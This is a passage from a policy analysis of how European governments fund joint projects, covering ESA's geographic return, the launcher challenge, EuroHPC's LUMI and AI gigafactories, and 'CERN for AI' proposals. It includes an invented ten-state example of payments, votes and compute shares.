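ESA signed contracts with Isar, RFA and PLD Space on 27 August 2026. Nine days later, Isar's Spectrum became the first rocket in the challenge to reach orbit. Isar was eight years old at the time (ESA, *Isar Aerospace achieves first launch to orbit from continental Europe*, 2026). Spectrum's previous flight, in March 2025, had lasted 30 seconds. Parsonson (2026) reported in *Isar Aerospace Could Launch Third Spectrum Rocket as Early as 26 November* that a third flight was close.

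This success is only weak evidence about the challenge, because Isar had developed the rocket before signing the contract, with support from private investors and Boost!, an earlier ESA programme. The challenge will have more influence on how often Isar flies and whether it can build a larger rocket.

The other companies have less time to spare. RFA took its first rocket apart in July after finding a problem during tests on the launch pad. In August, the head of RFA's majority owner, OHB, still hoped to launch this year. PLD Space now expects its first orbital flight in the first half of 2027, according to CNA's *PLD Space signs first commercial launch deal with Mitsubishi Electric*. MaiaSpace has always planned to fly in late 2027, so a short delay could make it miss the deadline.

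MaiaSpace also had no contract as of mid-November. ESA said the company had complicated the talks by asking for support through launch contracts instead of technical development (Parsonson, 2026, *ESA Explains Delay in Signing MaiaSpace Launcher Challenge Contract*). France had put its whole pledge into Component A, which pays out only after a rocket reaches orbit, while Germany put 89% of its money for Isar and RFA into developing upgrades. The French approach is safer for taxpayers if the rocket fails but gives the company less help before its first flight.

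It is also uncertain whether governments will enforce the deadlines. In *ESA Awards $634 Million in European Launcher Challenge Contracts*, De Selding (2026) finds it hard to imagine France, Germany or Spain abandoning their companies for missing the deadlines, especially as all three plan to spend more on military space.

### Freer companies, national money

Unlike with Ariane 6, companies in the challenge control the design of their own rockets and can choose suppliers without matching the contributions of a dozen governments. A French company that finds a better valve in Sweden can buy it there even if Sweden has not paid. ESA also did not give every interested country a winner or accept every company that had a potential sponsor.

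That freedom has not yet been tested in a hard case. Suppose MaiaSpace bought €40 million of parts from Italy, which contributed nothing to the challenge. French taxpayers would then pay for Italian work, which geographic return was meant to prevent. France might accept that in exchange for a cheaper rocket, or it might press MaiaSpace to buy French parts. Such pressure would be harder to see than ESA's formal rules, because it would be between a company and its main sponsor.

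The funding was more national than in an ordinary ESA programme. Isar did not have to compete with PLD Space for Spanish money, and PLD Space had little chance of getting German money. The four remaining companies received fairly similar amounts, even though, according to de Selding, ESA would rather have one or two companies that could compete with Ariane 6 in the early 2030s than four with small rockets. The money that governments assigned in Bremen could have given two companies about €390 million each, but ESA had no way to combine it because the companies had separate national sponsors.

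Spreading the money may be reasonable. Only one of the companies has reached orbit, and another has already failed, so choosing two in 2025 would have been risky. ESA might sensibly have supported several companies at first and then concentrated on the best. But that would be hard now if each government insists on keeping its own company in the competition.

Countries other than France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom provided only 5% of the launcher challenge's funding, compared with 15% of the support fund for Ariane 6. Many of them have companies that make parts for Ariane but no rocket company of their own. The Netherlands did not join. According to European Spaceflight's *Updated* (2025), joining would have required an extra €20 million from its government. If ESA used the same method for large satellites, countries that specialise in components might have less reason to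 pledge money before they knew which contractor would win.

We also cannot tell from the challenge how much governments would pay without geographic return. It raised more than ESA had asked for, but governments could direct their money to their own companies more precisely than under the ordinary rule. A better test would be a competition to build a large satellite with suppliers in ten countries, after which several governments had to change their contributions.

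### Fewer satellite companies to choose from

Such a test may soon become harder to arrange. In October 2025 Airbus, Thales and Leonardo announced that they would merge their satellite businesses to compete with Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. Agence Europe's *According to Josef Aschbacher, merger of satellite divisions* reports that Airbus would own 35% of the new company and the other two 32.5% each. It would be based in Toulouse, with about 25,000 employees across Europe and expected sales of €6.5 billion. The companies aimed to combine operations in 2027 if the European Commission approved the merger.

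Fair contribution depends on competition to keep prices down. For many large satellites, the merged company might have only one serious European rival, OHB, and for some it might have none. It could also do more of the work at its own sites, leaving less for independent suppliers.

The merger could reduce the duplication that Draghi criticised if the new company closed factories that do the same job. But a government that lost a factory would lose a reason to contribute. Under the ordinary rule, it could demand other work in proportion to its payments. Under fair contribution, the closure would lower its payment, and the countries that kept their factories would have to pay more.

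Aschbacher said that ESA would take the merger into account in its industrial policy and procurement, and would also work with companies outside it. ESA and its members planned to assess the merger's effects in detail in early 2026.

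## EuroHPC and the plans for a CERN for AI

European governments buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU, participating countries (some of them outside the EU) and private members. They mostly divide up time on the machines, whereas ESA's members divide up work. Sharing machine time is closer to what members of a joint AI project would want. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the partnership has procured 12 supercomputers. It also oversees 19 "AI factories", which offer free support to start-ups and small companies.

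### How EuroHPC divides computing time

The main rule, in Article 17 of EuroHPC's 2021 regulation, is that the EU's share of the time on each machine must be proportional to its share of the cost, up to a limit. An amendment in January 2026 left this article unchanged.

| Type of machine | Most the EU may pay | Most time the EU may get | Who pays the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end or quantum computer | 50% of purchase and operating costs | 50% | Host country or group of countries |
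| Mid-range computer | 35% of purchase and operating costs | 35% | Host country or group of countries |
| Computer for industry | 35% of purchase cost | 35% | Private companies |

When a group of countries (a hosting consortium) pays for a machine together, its members get the remaining time and agree among themselves how to split it.

Researchers and companies in the EU, or in countries associated with its research programmes, can apply for the EU's share of computing time. Expert reviewers choose between the applications. Public bodies and small companies developing new products generally pay nothing. Commercial users pay market prices and can have at most 20% of the EU's share.

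EuroHPC's arrangement resembles ESA's mix of mandatory and optional activities. Every EU country helps pay for the EU's share through the common budget, and its researchers can compete for computing time. A country that wants a guaranteed amount of time can also join a consortium.

EuroHPC's governing board monitors how much of the EU's share of computing time goes to users in each country. If the distribution looks unfair, the board can change the amounts set aside for different types of user or propose training to help weaker applicants. No country is guaranteed a minimum amount of this time, whereas ESA must steer contracts towards a country whose return coefficient is too low.

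### LUMI and its successor

LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, northern Finland, had an original budget of just over €202 million. The EU paid half, according to CSC, the Finnish computing centre that runs it. Eleven countries now make up the consortium that shares the other half: Finland, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. LUMI's *Resource allocation* explains that each country's share of computing time depends on its contribution, and that each distributes its share under its own national policies.

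The Czech Republic's share of LUMI is more than 2.2 million GPU hours a year, according to IT4Innovations' *Europe's most powerful supercomputer is fully available*. A GPU hour is one hour on one GPU, the type of processor that does most AI calculations. LUMI has 11,912 GPUs, which could supply about 104 million GPU hours a year if they ran constantly. The Czech share is therefore at least 2%, and somewhat more after allowing for maintenance.

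EuroHPC signed the €387.8 million hardware contract for LUMI-AI, LUMI's successor, in August 2026, and users should get access in the second half of 2027. The whole project will cost about €612 million, according to *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) by Sigma2, which manages Norway's national supercomputers.

| Contributor | Payment (€ million) | Share of the machine |
|---|---|---|
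| EU | 306 | 50% |
| Finland | Up to 250 | Up to 41% |
| Norway | 20.4 | 3.3% |
| Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia and Poland together | At least 35.6 | At least 6% |

Only the EU's and Norway's figures are firm. Finland's is the maximum it promised in March 2024 for a new EuroHPC supercomputer, according to *LUMI Supercomputer* (2025), an entry in an OECD database of AI policies. The last row is the amount that would be left for the other four countries to pay if Finland spent that maximum on LUMI-AI.

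Sigma2 says Norway's 3.3% share of the machine will provide more computing power and storage than the whole of Olivia, Norway's most powerful supercomputer. Norway could not have hosted the machine because EuroHPC's supercomputers must be in an EU member state.

### Computing time compared with contracts

The contractor building the LUMI-AI supercomputer is Bull, a French company that the French state bought outright earlier in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. France contributes through the EU budget but is not one of the six countries in the LUMI-AI consortium. The processors come from AMD, an American company.

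Under geographic return, Norway's 3.3% would have entitled Norwegian companies to about €13 million of the hardware contract. Bull would have had to find €13 million of suitable supercomputer parts made in Norway, as well as enough Estonian parts to match Estonia's share. EuroHPC's rules let it favour technology developed in the EU but don't divide a supercomputer contract by country, so it could look for the best machine.

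Computing time is also much easier to divide than factory work. A 3.3% share of the cost buys 3.3% of the hours, so a return coefficient for computing time would be 1 by design. Some hours are more useful than others, but EuroHPC requires the same security and quality of service for all users of the same type. The centres hosting its machines must also have the access times audited.

A country that receives computing time instead of contracts loses the industrial experience. A Norwegian company that had built part of LUMI-AI might have used those skills to win other work. ESA's geographic return rule can help a country build an industry it doesn't yet have, while computing time is most useful to countries that already have people who can use it. Computing time also can't be saved up, because unused hours are lost and the processors soon become outdated.

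EuroHPC uses national return for its research grants, but shares out access to the machines it buys. A country can give its grant money to researchers and companies at home, and can veto uses of that money that do not suit its national priorities. EuroHPC evaluates the proposals first, and each country then commits the money needed for its own winning applicants, which is close to ESA's idea of fair contribution.

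Proportional access works well for LUMI because thousands of separate projects can share it. A joint AI project might instead want to use all of its computers for months to train one model. Norway's share of LUMI-AI equals the whole machine for 12 days a year. If each member used its share separately, none could train as large a model as they could together. To do that, they would have to pool their time and find a way to share the finished model.

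### The AI gigafactories

The EU is planning much larger computing centres, called AI gigafactories. In *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the Council of the European Union defines them as facilities able to develop and run very large AI models, and expects each to have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI factories.

The EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, or promise to buy computing time of the same value. One or more participating countries must at least match this. A consortium, which will usually include private companies, pays the rest of the capital cost and all the running costs. The EU and the countries get access in proportion to their share of the capital cost. If the computing infrastructure cost €4 billion and governments paid only the minimum, the split would be as follows.

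| Contributor | Capital payment | Share of computing time |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €680 million | 17% |
| Participating countries | €680 million | 17% |
| Consortium | €2,640 million, plus running costs | 66% |

The regulation guarantees only the first two shares of the time. The consortium will presumably sell most of the rest to recover its costs. So although governments are starting these projects, private customers could use about two thirds of the capacity.

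A gigafactory must be in an EU member state, and the host government had to promise its share of the funding before EuroHPC invited bids. As in ESA's launcher challenge, even an excellent bidder cannot win unless a government backs it. A government can use money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund to support its own gigafactory even if EuroHPC rejects the bid for EU funding.

A gigafactory can have sites in several countries, as long as one consortium runs it and fast networks connect the sites. At least one site must be large enough to count as a gigafactory by itself, so governments can't meet the requirement by giving each country a small data centre.

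### Who decides

EuroHPC's governing board chooses the winning consortia. Approval requires the EU's vote plus the votes of at least 55% of the participating EU member states, representing at least 65% of those states' population. Norway can help pay for a gigafactory but has no vote on its location.

Once a gigafactory exists, participating countries vote on it in proportion to what they have committed, and decisions need 75% of all votes, with absent members' votes counted in the total. If the EU keeps half the votes, as it does in choosing the consortia, the EU can block any decision, and so can any country that supplies more than half of the participating countries' money. At ESA, by contrast, every participating state has an equal vote on an optional programme's annual budget.

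These votes cover only a few major questions, because the consortium runs the gigafactory. Governments must approve changes of ownership or strategic purpose, plans to move critical assets outside the EU, and sensitive agreements that give foreign organisations access. During negotiations over the regulation, member states strengthened the safeguards against outside participants that might threaten European security, according to a note from the Council of the European Union (2025).

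The EU can give some of its computing time free to European teams developing advanced open models. EuroHPC would choose the teams in an EU-wide competition, and public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe would get access to the results. The models would be available to everyone, even though countries would share the computing time according to what they paid.

### How far the gigafactories had got by December 2026

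The European Commission had planned to open the competition in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities*, but EuroHPC opened it at the end of July. On 13 November, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

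The EU may need to find more money. If all €30 billion went into computing infrastructure, the EU's 17% share would be €5.1 billion. The regulation allots EuroHPC at most €4.12 billion of EU money for all its work, including ordinary supercomputers and quantum technology. The EU can add funds from other programmes if EuroHPC's other members contribute too. It can also pay less than 17%, but it would then get less computing time.

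### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

A gigafactory only provides computers, and some researchers want European governments to go further and develop advanced AI in a joint institution, often called a "CERN for AI" after the particle-physics laboratory. In 2024, von der Leyen proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources in a similar way. Supporters hope to make AI more trustworthy and Europe less dependent on foreign companies, while sceptics doubt that a public project that starts late could compete with companies that have far more money.

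The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the institution would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. It proposes equipping the institution with about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, which Juijn and colleagues thought would be enough to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

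| Item | Cost over three years (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| Superchips | 13.0 |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | 6.5 |
| Connections between the chips | 5.0 |
| 3,000 staff | 4.5 |
| Energy | 1.5 |
| Other operations | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **31.5** |

The energy figure looks too high, since the assumptions in the report's footnotes give about €0.9 billion, but this changes the total by only 2%. A bigger problem is that the leading companies' spending has grown so much that CFG's budget would no longer match it. Microsoft alone planned about $170 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Juijn and colleagues wanted the institution to try neglected research approaches instead of copying American companies, which might make matching those companies' spending less important, but they also thought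 any successful approach would need a lot of compute.

In the cost breakdown, energy and other operations come to about 10% of the capital cost over three years. If a gigafactory's costs are similar, the gigafactory rules give governments a modest discount. Governments that pay 34% of the capital cost and none of the running costs will get 34% of the computing time for about 31% of the total cost.

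### Who would pay, vote and benefit

A second report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), sets out how the institution could operate. The EU, member governments and private partners would provide most of the initial funding, and countries hosting computing centres might pay extra. Later, the institution could earn money by licensing models and renting out spare computing capacity.

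The founders would be EU countries and close partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada and Norway. Each would have one representative on a governing board, and votes would depend partly on how much each country paid. The report gives no formula. If 30 countries shared half the votes equally and the other half in proportion to their payments, a country paying 20% of the budget would have 11.7% of the votes, and one paying 0.5% would have 1.9%. Major decisions would need a large majority.

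Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive research and services. Under the 2024 report's proposal, governments would also have to meet strict cybersecurity standards before they could see the most sensitive research, so a member that paid its full share could still lack access to some of the work it had funded.

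CFG proposes three ways to distribute the institution's models, depending on how dangerous they are:

- At first, it would publish models openly, so that anyone could use and adapt them.
- If a model were too dangerous to publish, approved companies could get its weights in return for helping to fund a programme.
- For the most dangerous models, the institution would keep the weights and let customers use the model through its own service.

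These stages would give member governments different benefits. In the first, a country that paid nothing could use an open model as freely as one that paid €5 billion. In the second, the companies that received the weights might be concentrated in a few countries. The third would make it easiest to reserve access for members, because the institution could measure and limit each country's use, much as LUMI does with computing time. CFG suggests that revenue from the service could also pay for new ways to share benefits among members, but it does not set national shares.

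### What the plan takes from ESA

Petropoulos and colleagues want their proposed institution to follow ESA's management model, in which the Council sets strategy and the Director General handles daily management.

The plans for a CERN for AI do not adopt geographic return. Their chapters on governance, membership and funding contain no rule linking a country's payments to contracts for its companies. They also warn that governments with too much influence over programme funding might favour projects that help their own industries, and ESA's optional programmes give governments that influence.

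CFG would allow something similar for companies, which could fund a particular programme in return for part of the rights to the results. The report describes no equivalent choice for governments, although a country might want one for the same reasons. Estonia, for example, might care more about AI for cybersecurity than for drug discovery.

The plan would still spread some work geographically. Sensitive research would happen at a central site, while less sensitive programmes could fund universities and companies in many countries. CFG presents this partly as a way for more members to benefit from hosting research. Geographic return has the same political aim, but the plan has no return coefficient and doesn't guarantee members a share of the work, so small countries would have to trust the institution's managers to give them some of it.

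### Is CERN the right comparison?

CFG's proposed institution would differ from CERN in ways that can make the comparison misleading. Particle physicists want other scientists to see their results, and a rival country gains little by stealing the data. CFG expects spies and criminals to target its institution, so it would keep some research secret and screen staff for the most sensitive work. It also wants the institution to license products, help European companies compete, and accept a lot of private money.

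Petropoulos and colleagues modelled their proposed research structure more on ARPA than on CERN. ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, gives its programme directors unusual freedom to choose projects and partners. They also preferred a joint undertaking like EuroHPC to CERN's legal form, an organisation set up by its own treaty, which would take too long to create. EuroHPC began operating ten months after it was proposed. However, it struggled to recruit specialists and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023.

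The comparison with CERN is still useful in some ways. CERN lets countries pool money for equipment they could not afford alone, and it has different levels of membership. Its members also commit to funding it for at least seven years. CFG wants similarly long commitments because AI chips last only about four years on average, so the equipment bought with the first €35 billion would soon need replacing.

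People who call for a "CERN for AI" can also disagree about who should belong. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who commented on CFG's blueprint, has proposed a broader version in which many countries, and perhaps companies, would pool their resources in one civilian project to develop AI safely and in the interests of the whole world. CFG's institution is meant to strengthen Europe and a few trusted partners. Broader membership would bring in more money and might reduce the incentive to race, but it would also make it harder to agree on who could hold the weights of a dangerous model.

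### One site or many?

Juijn and colleagues argue strongly against giving every member its own part of the infrastructure. During a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, and long distances between them slow the work. In 2024 they estimated that, because EuroHPC spread its money over many sites, no single machine could have more than about 5,000 of Nvidia's newest superchips; Google had ordered 400,000. They also mention a European project in which 16 countries had less than €100 million between them to train models in their own languages.

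The report recommends one to five campuses for the computers and a single site for the researchers, which does not need to be near the computers. Computers need cheap, reliable power and plenty of land, while researchers may prefer a large city with good transport. Five equal campuses would have 40,000 superchips each, enough, according to the report, for any one of them to train a model comparable to those leading companies were then developing.

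Juijn and colleagues acknowledge that a more distributed institution could bring more diverse opinions, easier access and more experimentation, but they still favour a central site because top AI researchers are so scarce. The 2025 report still proposes a central site, connected to programmes and computing centres elsewhere.

National centres could do much of the work that does not require a huge cluster. A university in Prague might test a model's reliability in Czech, or a hospital in Oslo might adapt one for medical research, without holding the weights of the most dangerous models. EuroHPC already has a network of this kind in its AI factories, and the gigafactory regulation allows the new centres to connect to it. This would give more countries a visible part in the project, but the most sought-after jobs and the most sensitive knowledge would stay at the central site.

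## The cases compared, and what would suit a joint AI project

European governments have tried both compulsory and voluntary payments, and have offered each other several kinds of benefit in return.

| Case | Who had to pay | What came back | Who could block or leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europa rocket | Six European governments, at negotiated shares | A part of the rocket for each to build | Britain cut its share and later refused to pay for overruns | No satellite reached orbit |
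| ESA science programme | Every member, by national income | Contracts, and data for scientists everywhere | Any member can block the budget; leaving means leaving ESA | Missions planned over decades on a slowly growing budget |
| Ariane 6 | Nobody; 13 states volunteered | Factory work, roughly in proportion to payment | France could block a new phase alone under the default rules | All ten flights reached orbit, but the rocket was four years late and needs subsidies |
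| TRUTHS climate satellite | Nobody; six states volunteered | Contracts, largely British | Britain, which had committed 88% of the money, stopped paying | Cancelled |
| Galileo after 2007 | Every EU member, through the common budget | A free signal; contracts went to the best bidders | No member could opt out | A new main contractor, apparently at a lower price; service three years late |
| European Launcher Challenge | Nobody; ten states volunteered | Money for their own rocket companies | Each government could withhold money from a company | One rocket in orbit, one company insolvent |
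| LUMI supercomputer | The EU paid half; 11 countries volunteered the rest | Computing time in proportion to payment | Each country chose whether to join | In use, with a successor on order |

Britain withheld money in three of these cases, and the damage depended on how much the project relied on British money. Europa kept flying for three years after Britain refused to pay for overruns, but TRUTHS ended after Britain withheld funding. In the launcher challenge, only Orbex was left short of money.

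Dividing work between countries has had mixed results. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, while Ariane 6 has reached orbit on all ten of its flights, probably in part because one prime contractor is responsible for the whole rocket. Compulsory payment has also had mixed results. It kept the science programme going but also kept it small, whereas the EU budget absorbed a large increase in the cost of Galileo. At LUMI, members got a return in proportion to their payments, and this did not affect who supplied the machine.

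### Where the money goes in AI

Geographic return requires work that companies in every paying country can do. The best public evidence on a leading AI developer's costs comes from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, which published its finances in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The table uses figures for the first half of 2026 from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Adding the operating loss to revenue gives total costs of about $17 billion.

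| Cost | Amount ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training, research and internal use | At least 5.93 | 35% |
| Compute for paying customers | 2.38 | 14% |
| Compute for free users | Up to 0.64 | 4% |
| Everything else, including staff and sales | About 8.0 | 47% |

Compute therefore made up 53% of Anthropic's costs. It would take a larger share at a new institution that had to equip itself. Petropoulos and colleagues propose spending about €25 billion of a total €30–35 billion on data centres.

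Most of that money would go on equipment. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that a data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of this, and the rest goes on the building, cooling, electrical equipment, labour and land.

Even the United States buys most of this equipment abroad. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) assumes that imports make up 75% of the recent increase in American data centre investment, with shares of about 90% for computers, 80% for communication equipment and 10% for construction. He adds that trade data suggest the true share could be higher. The high import share is the main reason he finds that the building boom has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%.

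At the same rate, if a European project spent €1 billion on a data centre, €250 million would go to companies across all its member countries, and much of that would go to the host country. Spending on electricity would not spread the money much further, because the host's power companies would probably receive most of it. The assumptions in Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* imply that electricity for a one-gigawatt centre would cost about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the centre's total annual cost.

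Research is easier to divide. At the three developers for which Epoch AI gives figures (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai), final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research and development compute. The rest went on experiments and on models the companies never released. Some experiments could run at smaller sites in other countries, which weakens the argument for putting everything in one place. But researchers often choose their next experiment after seeing the last one's results, so fixing each country's share of the work in advance could slow them down.

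### Size and speed

Amazon expects to make $220 billion of capital investments in 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, up to $205 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). ESA's budget for the year is about $9.7 billion, at $1.17 to the euro. At the expected rate, Amazon would invest in about six weeks as much as ESA's members pledged in Bremen for three years.

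Amazon and Alphabet also build data centres for millions of customers, so a research laboratory is a fairer comparison. ESA's annual budget would have paid for roughly four fifths of the training, research and internal computing that Anthropic was buying in early 2026. Governments contributing on ESA's scale could therefore afford a serious laboratory, but they would have to keep increasing their payments, because Anthropic's total compute bill was 3.8 times as high as a year earlier.

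ESA's subscription rounds, about three years apart, look slow compared with the pace of AI development. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the record would rise about 35-fold between one subscription round and the next. Models change quickly too. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions versions 4.7, 4.8 and 5 of Anthropic's Opus model, and by September 2026 the company had released version 5.5.

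Yet companies commit to computing capacity over much longer periods. Anthropic buys some of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and has signed contracts with Google until 2033 and Amazon until 2036. A three-year subscription could work for buying machines, as long as governments did not also specify which models to train. Governments often earmark their ESA money for particular projects. In a joint AI project, they would do better to agree on the capacity and general purpose, and let the managers change the research plan between meetings.

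### What members could get instead of contracts

**Computing time** is easy to measure and divide, as LUMI shows. But any hours that members use separately are unavailable for training a shared model.

**Access to the finished model** would avoid that problem during training. Afterwards, the project could run the model on its own machines and give each member a quota. There is a precedent in Article IX of the ESA Convention, which lets states that fund a programme obtain its products at their own expense. But running a model also takes compute, so heavy use by members could delay work on the next one. Serving paying customers and free users takes up to a third of Anthropic's compute.

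**Revenue** would appeal to finance ministries, but they could not rely on it. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $693 million, although it made a profit in the second quarter. A public laboratory that started later and published many of its models would probably earn much less.

**Staff places** would give a country experience that computing time cannot. Under Article XII of the Convention, ESA must recruit on qualifications while taking into account "an adequate distribution of posts among nationals". If an institution with 3,000 staff allocated posts in proportion to payments, a country paying 5% would get 150. Petropoulos and colleagues hope that scientists would take new techniques back to their home institutions. They could also take secrets with them, and strict quotas would make it harder to hire the best researchers,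 so ESA's looser wording seems wiser.

ESA also has a useful rule for latecomers. Under Article XIII, new members that did not belong to ESA's predecessors make a special payment related to the value of ESA's assets. This discourages countries from waiting until others have taken the early risks. A similar payment would be hard to set for an AI project because its computing equipment loses value quickly. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $7 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three.

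### Sharing results and protecting the weights

Copying Article III of the Convention would be dangerous, because the article lets every member freely use the inventions and technical data that ESA owns. Model weights would probably count as technical data, so if the project owned them, even a member that had paid only for the compulsory activities could ask for a copy and let its companies use it.

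Each additional copy of a model's weights gives thieves another chance to steal them. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of theft in a given year, ten copies would raise the chance of losing at least one to 9.6%. Someone who stole a satellite design would still need a factory to build it, but someone who stole the weights would need only enough computers to run the model.

Article III lets a government withhold information for security reasons if it obtained that information outside ESA, but it contains no similar exception for ESA's own results. A joint AI project would need an exception for its own results. It could share most safety findings with all members and let them use the model remotely, while keeping the model's weights at a secure site.

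The country hosting that site could then cut off the others in a crisis. A second secure copy in another member country would reduce this danger but somewhat increase the risk of theft. A treaty could promise continued access, but members that depended on the model every day would have little time to enforce it.

### An invented project with ten states

Suppose ten states, A to J, agree to spend €30 billion. The project and its numbers are invented, apart from Furman's import share. It has three parts:

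- **A compulsory core, €6 billion**, for safety research, testing and security. All ten states pay in proportion to national income. A third of the money buys equipment from outside the group.
- **A frontier option, €18 billion**, for training a large general model. The data centre costs €15 billion, of which 75% goes to suppliers outside the group. The other €3 billion pays for research.
- **An applied option, €6 billion**, for models used in medicine and public services. Again, a third buys equipment from outside.

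State H has cheap electricity and hosts the data centre. For simplicity, assume its companies get all €3.75 billion of the data centre spending that stays within the group. To compensate, the other five participants in the frontier option share all of its research contracts. In the core and the applied option, each state gets work in exact proportion to what it pays.

If members instead receive computing time, the project keeps 70% of the main machine for joint work. The six states that paid for it divide the remaining 30%. The last column shows each state's share as days of use of the whole machine.

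| State | Core (€ billion) | Frontier (€ billion) | Applied (€ billion) | Total paid (€ billion) | Contracts (€ billion) | Return coefficient | Machine days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.44 | 7.20 | – | 8.64 | 2.21 | 0.52 | 44 |
| B | 1.08 | 4.50 | 1.20 | 6.78 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 27 |
| C | 0.90 | 2.70 | 1.20 | 4.80 | 1.87 | 0.79 | 16 |
| D | 0.72 | 1.80 | – | 2.52 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 11 |
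| E | 0.54 | – | 1.80 | 2.34 | 1.56 | 1.36 | – |
| F | 0.42 | 1.08 | – | 1.50 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 7 |
| G | 0.30 | – | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.36 | – |
| H | 0.24 | 0.72 | – | 0.96 | 3.91 | 8.28 | 4 |
| I | 0.18 | – | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 1.36 | – |
| J | 0.18 | – | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.36 | – |
| **Total** | **6.00** | **18.00** | **6.00** | **30.00** | **14.75** | | **109** |

**Contract return** works badly here because less than half of the money is spent on work in the ten states. H gets about €4 of contracts for every €1 it pays, and A gets 26 cents. Five states have a coefficient below 0.8, the lowest limit ESA's Council may set.

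Changing the weights would improve the coefficients without bringing companies any more money. Within the frontier option alone, the five states other than H have a coefficient of 0.46. If the project counted H's contracts at 25% of their value, as ESRO did with building work, that coefficient would rise to 0.79.

**Compute return** suits A much better, since A pays 40% of the frontier option and gets 40% of the time available to members. H gets only four days but keeps most of the local construction work, which has to happen where the data centre is. J has more reason to prefer contract return. Under compute return, it would get no time on the main machine, and if the project gave contracts to the best bidders, J's companies might lose some or all of their €320 million of work. J might have few researchers able to use computing time anyway.

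### Who can block it, and what happens when one state leaves

Under ESA's rules, all ten states would have to agree on the core budget, so J could block an increase even though it pays only 3% of the core.

A new phase of the frontier option would need the votes of four of its six participants, together paying at least two thirds of the money. A could block it alone, and D, F and H could block it together, with 20% of the money. An annual budget within the agreed envelope would need only the votes of four states, so C, D, F and H could pass one against A and B, which pay 65%.

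In the applied option, E pays 30% and could not block a new phase alone. With J's 5%, it could.

Suppose the frontier option's cost rises to €22 billion, 22% above the original envelope. Any participant may then leave, and B does. By that point the project has authority for €12 billion of contracts, so B owes its 25% share of that, €3 billion, instead of the €5.5 billion it would pay by staying. If the other five cover the difference in proportion to their shares, A's bill rises to €10.1 billion, compared with €8.8 billion if B had stayed and €7.2 billion under the original envelope.

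After B leaves, a new phase needs the votes of four of the five states left, so F and H, which together hold 13% of the remaining shares, can block it. Those five states would gain B's 27 days on the machine. But B would keep the rights it had already acquired, so a government could be tempted to wait for the first useful model and then leave.

Long computing contracts would make leaving less attractive. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic can cancel most of its large deals only in limited circumstances, such as a serious breach by the supplier. If the invented project had authority for all €18 billion of contracts from the start, B would owe €4.5 billion when it left. A clause in the Declaration making leavers pay their full original share would have the same effect.

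Another weakness of the 20% rule for AI is that it doesn't distinguish between a rise in the price of the planned machine and the cost of a bigger one that members want in order to keep up with competitors. Anthropic's compute bill grew fast enough in the year to mid-2026 that, at a steady rate, it would have risen 20% in less than two months. A joint AI project should probably reserve the right to leave for increases in the cost of an agreed capacity, and treat any expansion as a new phase. It would then need to let a state that was outvoted on an expansion keep its existing share without paying for the new phase.

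### Should safety research be compulsory?

ESA's experience suggests that voluntary funding for shared needs is unreliable. Its early telecommunications studies fell far short of their funding target in Bremen, though a climate-data programme had exceeded its target three years earlier. If safety research were optional in a joint AI project, it might be well funded in one round and poorly funded in the next. A government could also pay for a powerful model and leave others to find out whether it was safe.

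That is a good reason to put general safety research in the core, especially research that helps countries whether or not they pay. But as with ESA's science budget, the least willing member could keep the core's funding low. In the invented project, the core is 20% of total spending. If the frontier option doubled to €36 billion and the core stayed the same, the core's share would fall to 12.5%.

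A compulsory charge on each option could keep safety spending in proportion to spending on the options. A 10% charge would raise €2.4 billion at first and €4.2 billion after the frontier option doubled. ESA already allocates some support costs to its optional programmes, so this would not be a big change from its practice. The charge could pay for testing and securing the models each option produced, while the core paid for research that applied to all of them.

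Money alone would not give the safety researchers any authority. E, G, I and J help pay for the core but cannot vote on matters that concern only the frontier option. If the core's researchers found a dangerous flaw in the frontier model, the six participants in that option could release it anyway. The agreement would have to specify who can stop a release, which ESA's funding rules do not cover.

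### Attempts to copy ESA elsewhere

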